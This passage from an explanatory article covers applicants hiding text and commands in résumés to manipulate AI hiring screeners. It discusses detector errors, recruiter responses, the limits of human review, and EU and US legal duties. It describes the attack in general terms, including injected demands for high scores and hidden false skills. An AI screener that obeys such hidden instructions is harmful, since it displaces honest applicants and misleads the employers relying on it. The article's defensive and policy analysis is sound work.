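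Detectors can also harm applicants. A detector can correctly flag hidden text that an applicant didn't know was in their template, a possibility raised in Duke University's article. About one in seven of the résumés flagged by hireEZ's cheaper detector had not been manipulated, and were mostly flagged because of innocent formatting.

The Star reports that Greenhouse processes some 300 million applications a year. At that volume, even a detector that wrongly flagged honest résumés as rarely as hireEZ's cheaper one would flag about half a million of them a year. Someone who sends the same badly converted file to 50 employers may also trigger the same detector each time.

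A third harm arises when staff read an AI summary instead of the application. Greenhouse's *Candidate Insights* describes an assistant that answers recruiters' questions about a candidate, using records such as the application and interviewers' feedback. The assistant does not score candidates or advise on decisions, so an injected demand for a high score cannot work directly, but a false or selective answer could still influence the recruiter. The document's security section covers encryption, which protects the data from outsiders but does not address misleading text within it.

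### Rejecting flagged files or reviewing them

Recruiters who find hidden text respond in different ways. The Star describes one at the e-commerce company Commercetools who finds it almost every week and rejects the candidate. Another, at the British firm SPG Resourcing, phoned the applicant. He apologised but later said he saw nothing wrong with hiding the text, and he did not get the job. The second recruiter said that some managers admire the trick and others consider it deceitful, so without a policy the outcome depends on which manager reviews the application.

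Automatic rejection takes little effort, treats every flag alike and may deter people from hiding instructions. But it rejects every applicant the detector flags by mistake, and it can't distinguish a deliberate command from text left over from a template. It is also hard to justify as a way to save work. If 1% of 10,000 applications were flagged, a recruiter would have 100 to check, and each check would be quick if the detector located the hidden passage.

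When vendors stress that a person makes the final decision, they are describing a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the software's recommendations can influence that person. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. The experiment concerned bias, not injected text, but a reviewer has no obvious way to tell which of the two produced a confident recommendation.

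A reviewer also can't correct a decision about someone whose file they never open. According to Computer Weekly, LinkedIn says its Hiring Assistant reduces the number of candidate profiles that recruiters review by 62%. Human review therefore covers fewer people and leaves out those the software ranked low.

Flagged applicants can face the same problem. Greenhouse describes its fraud signals as "not a definitive assessment" of whether an applicant is authentic, but recruiters can tick a box to exclude everyone with a strong signal from their search results. If a vendor handled hidden text this way, a recruiter could reject flagged applicants without looking at their applications, even though the software had formally rejected nobody.

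Review works best when the reviewer sees the original page and the flagged passage before any score or summary. The employer can meanwhile remove the hidden text and run the evaluator again, so that the verdict is based on what a person could read. If the passage looks deliberate, the employer can ask the applicant about it before deciding. HiPeople lets staff override a flag and logs each override, giving the employer a record of its detector's mistakes.

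Greenhouse recommends investigating possible fraud after an initial check of skills and qualifications, to save effort on applicants who would have been rejected anyway. That makes sense for a suspicious phone number, but hidden text may already have distorted the initial check. An employer should therefore deal with hidden text before finalising the shortlist, while any applicant it displaced can still regain a place.

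### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a defence against manipulation by applicants. It classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to make such a system resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

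The article does not mention résumés or prompt injection, but a hidden command is plainly an input designed to cause a mistake. Nobody authorises an applicant to set the verdict, although a vendor might argue that the applicant is authorised to submit text. False skills hidden in a résumé are a less clear case, because the model may process them as intended and still reach the wrong result.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, and disregard or reverse its output. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary could hardly provide that oversight.

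The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Until then, the main European limit on automated rejection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions with significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person consented, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another organisation relies heavily on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a vendor that scores applicants, even if the vendor says that its customer makes the decision.

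New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit and told candidates in advance that the tool will be used. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not test whether an applicant can manipulate the tool, so a screener could pass and still follow commands written in a résumé.

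California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They could affect an injection detector as well as an evaluator. An employer that automatically rejected flagged applicants might have to defend the result if the detector wrongly flagged one protected group more often than others.

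The state's privacy regulator has also adopted rules on automated decisions, with compliance due from 1 January 2027. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is a useful test for an employer's review of flagged files, even where the rules don't apply.

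Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the least settled of these laws, would require employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also let rejected applicants correct inaccurate personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Those rights would help applicants whom a detector had wrongly flagged. But legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so employers should check whether the 2024 text still applies.

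The New York and California rules and Colorado's 2024 act mainly protect applicants from unfair treatment by employers and their software. None expressly requires a screener to resist manipulation by applicants, or sets out how employers should treat applicants who attempt it. An honest applicant who loses a place to someone with a manipulated résumé would therefore have little legal recourse, unless the result also involved discrimination or broke another rule.
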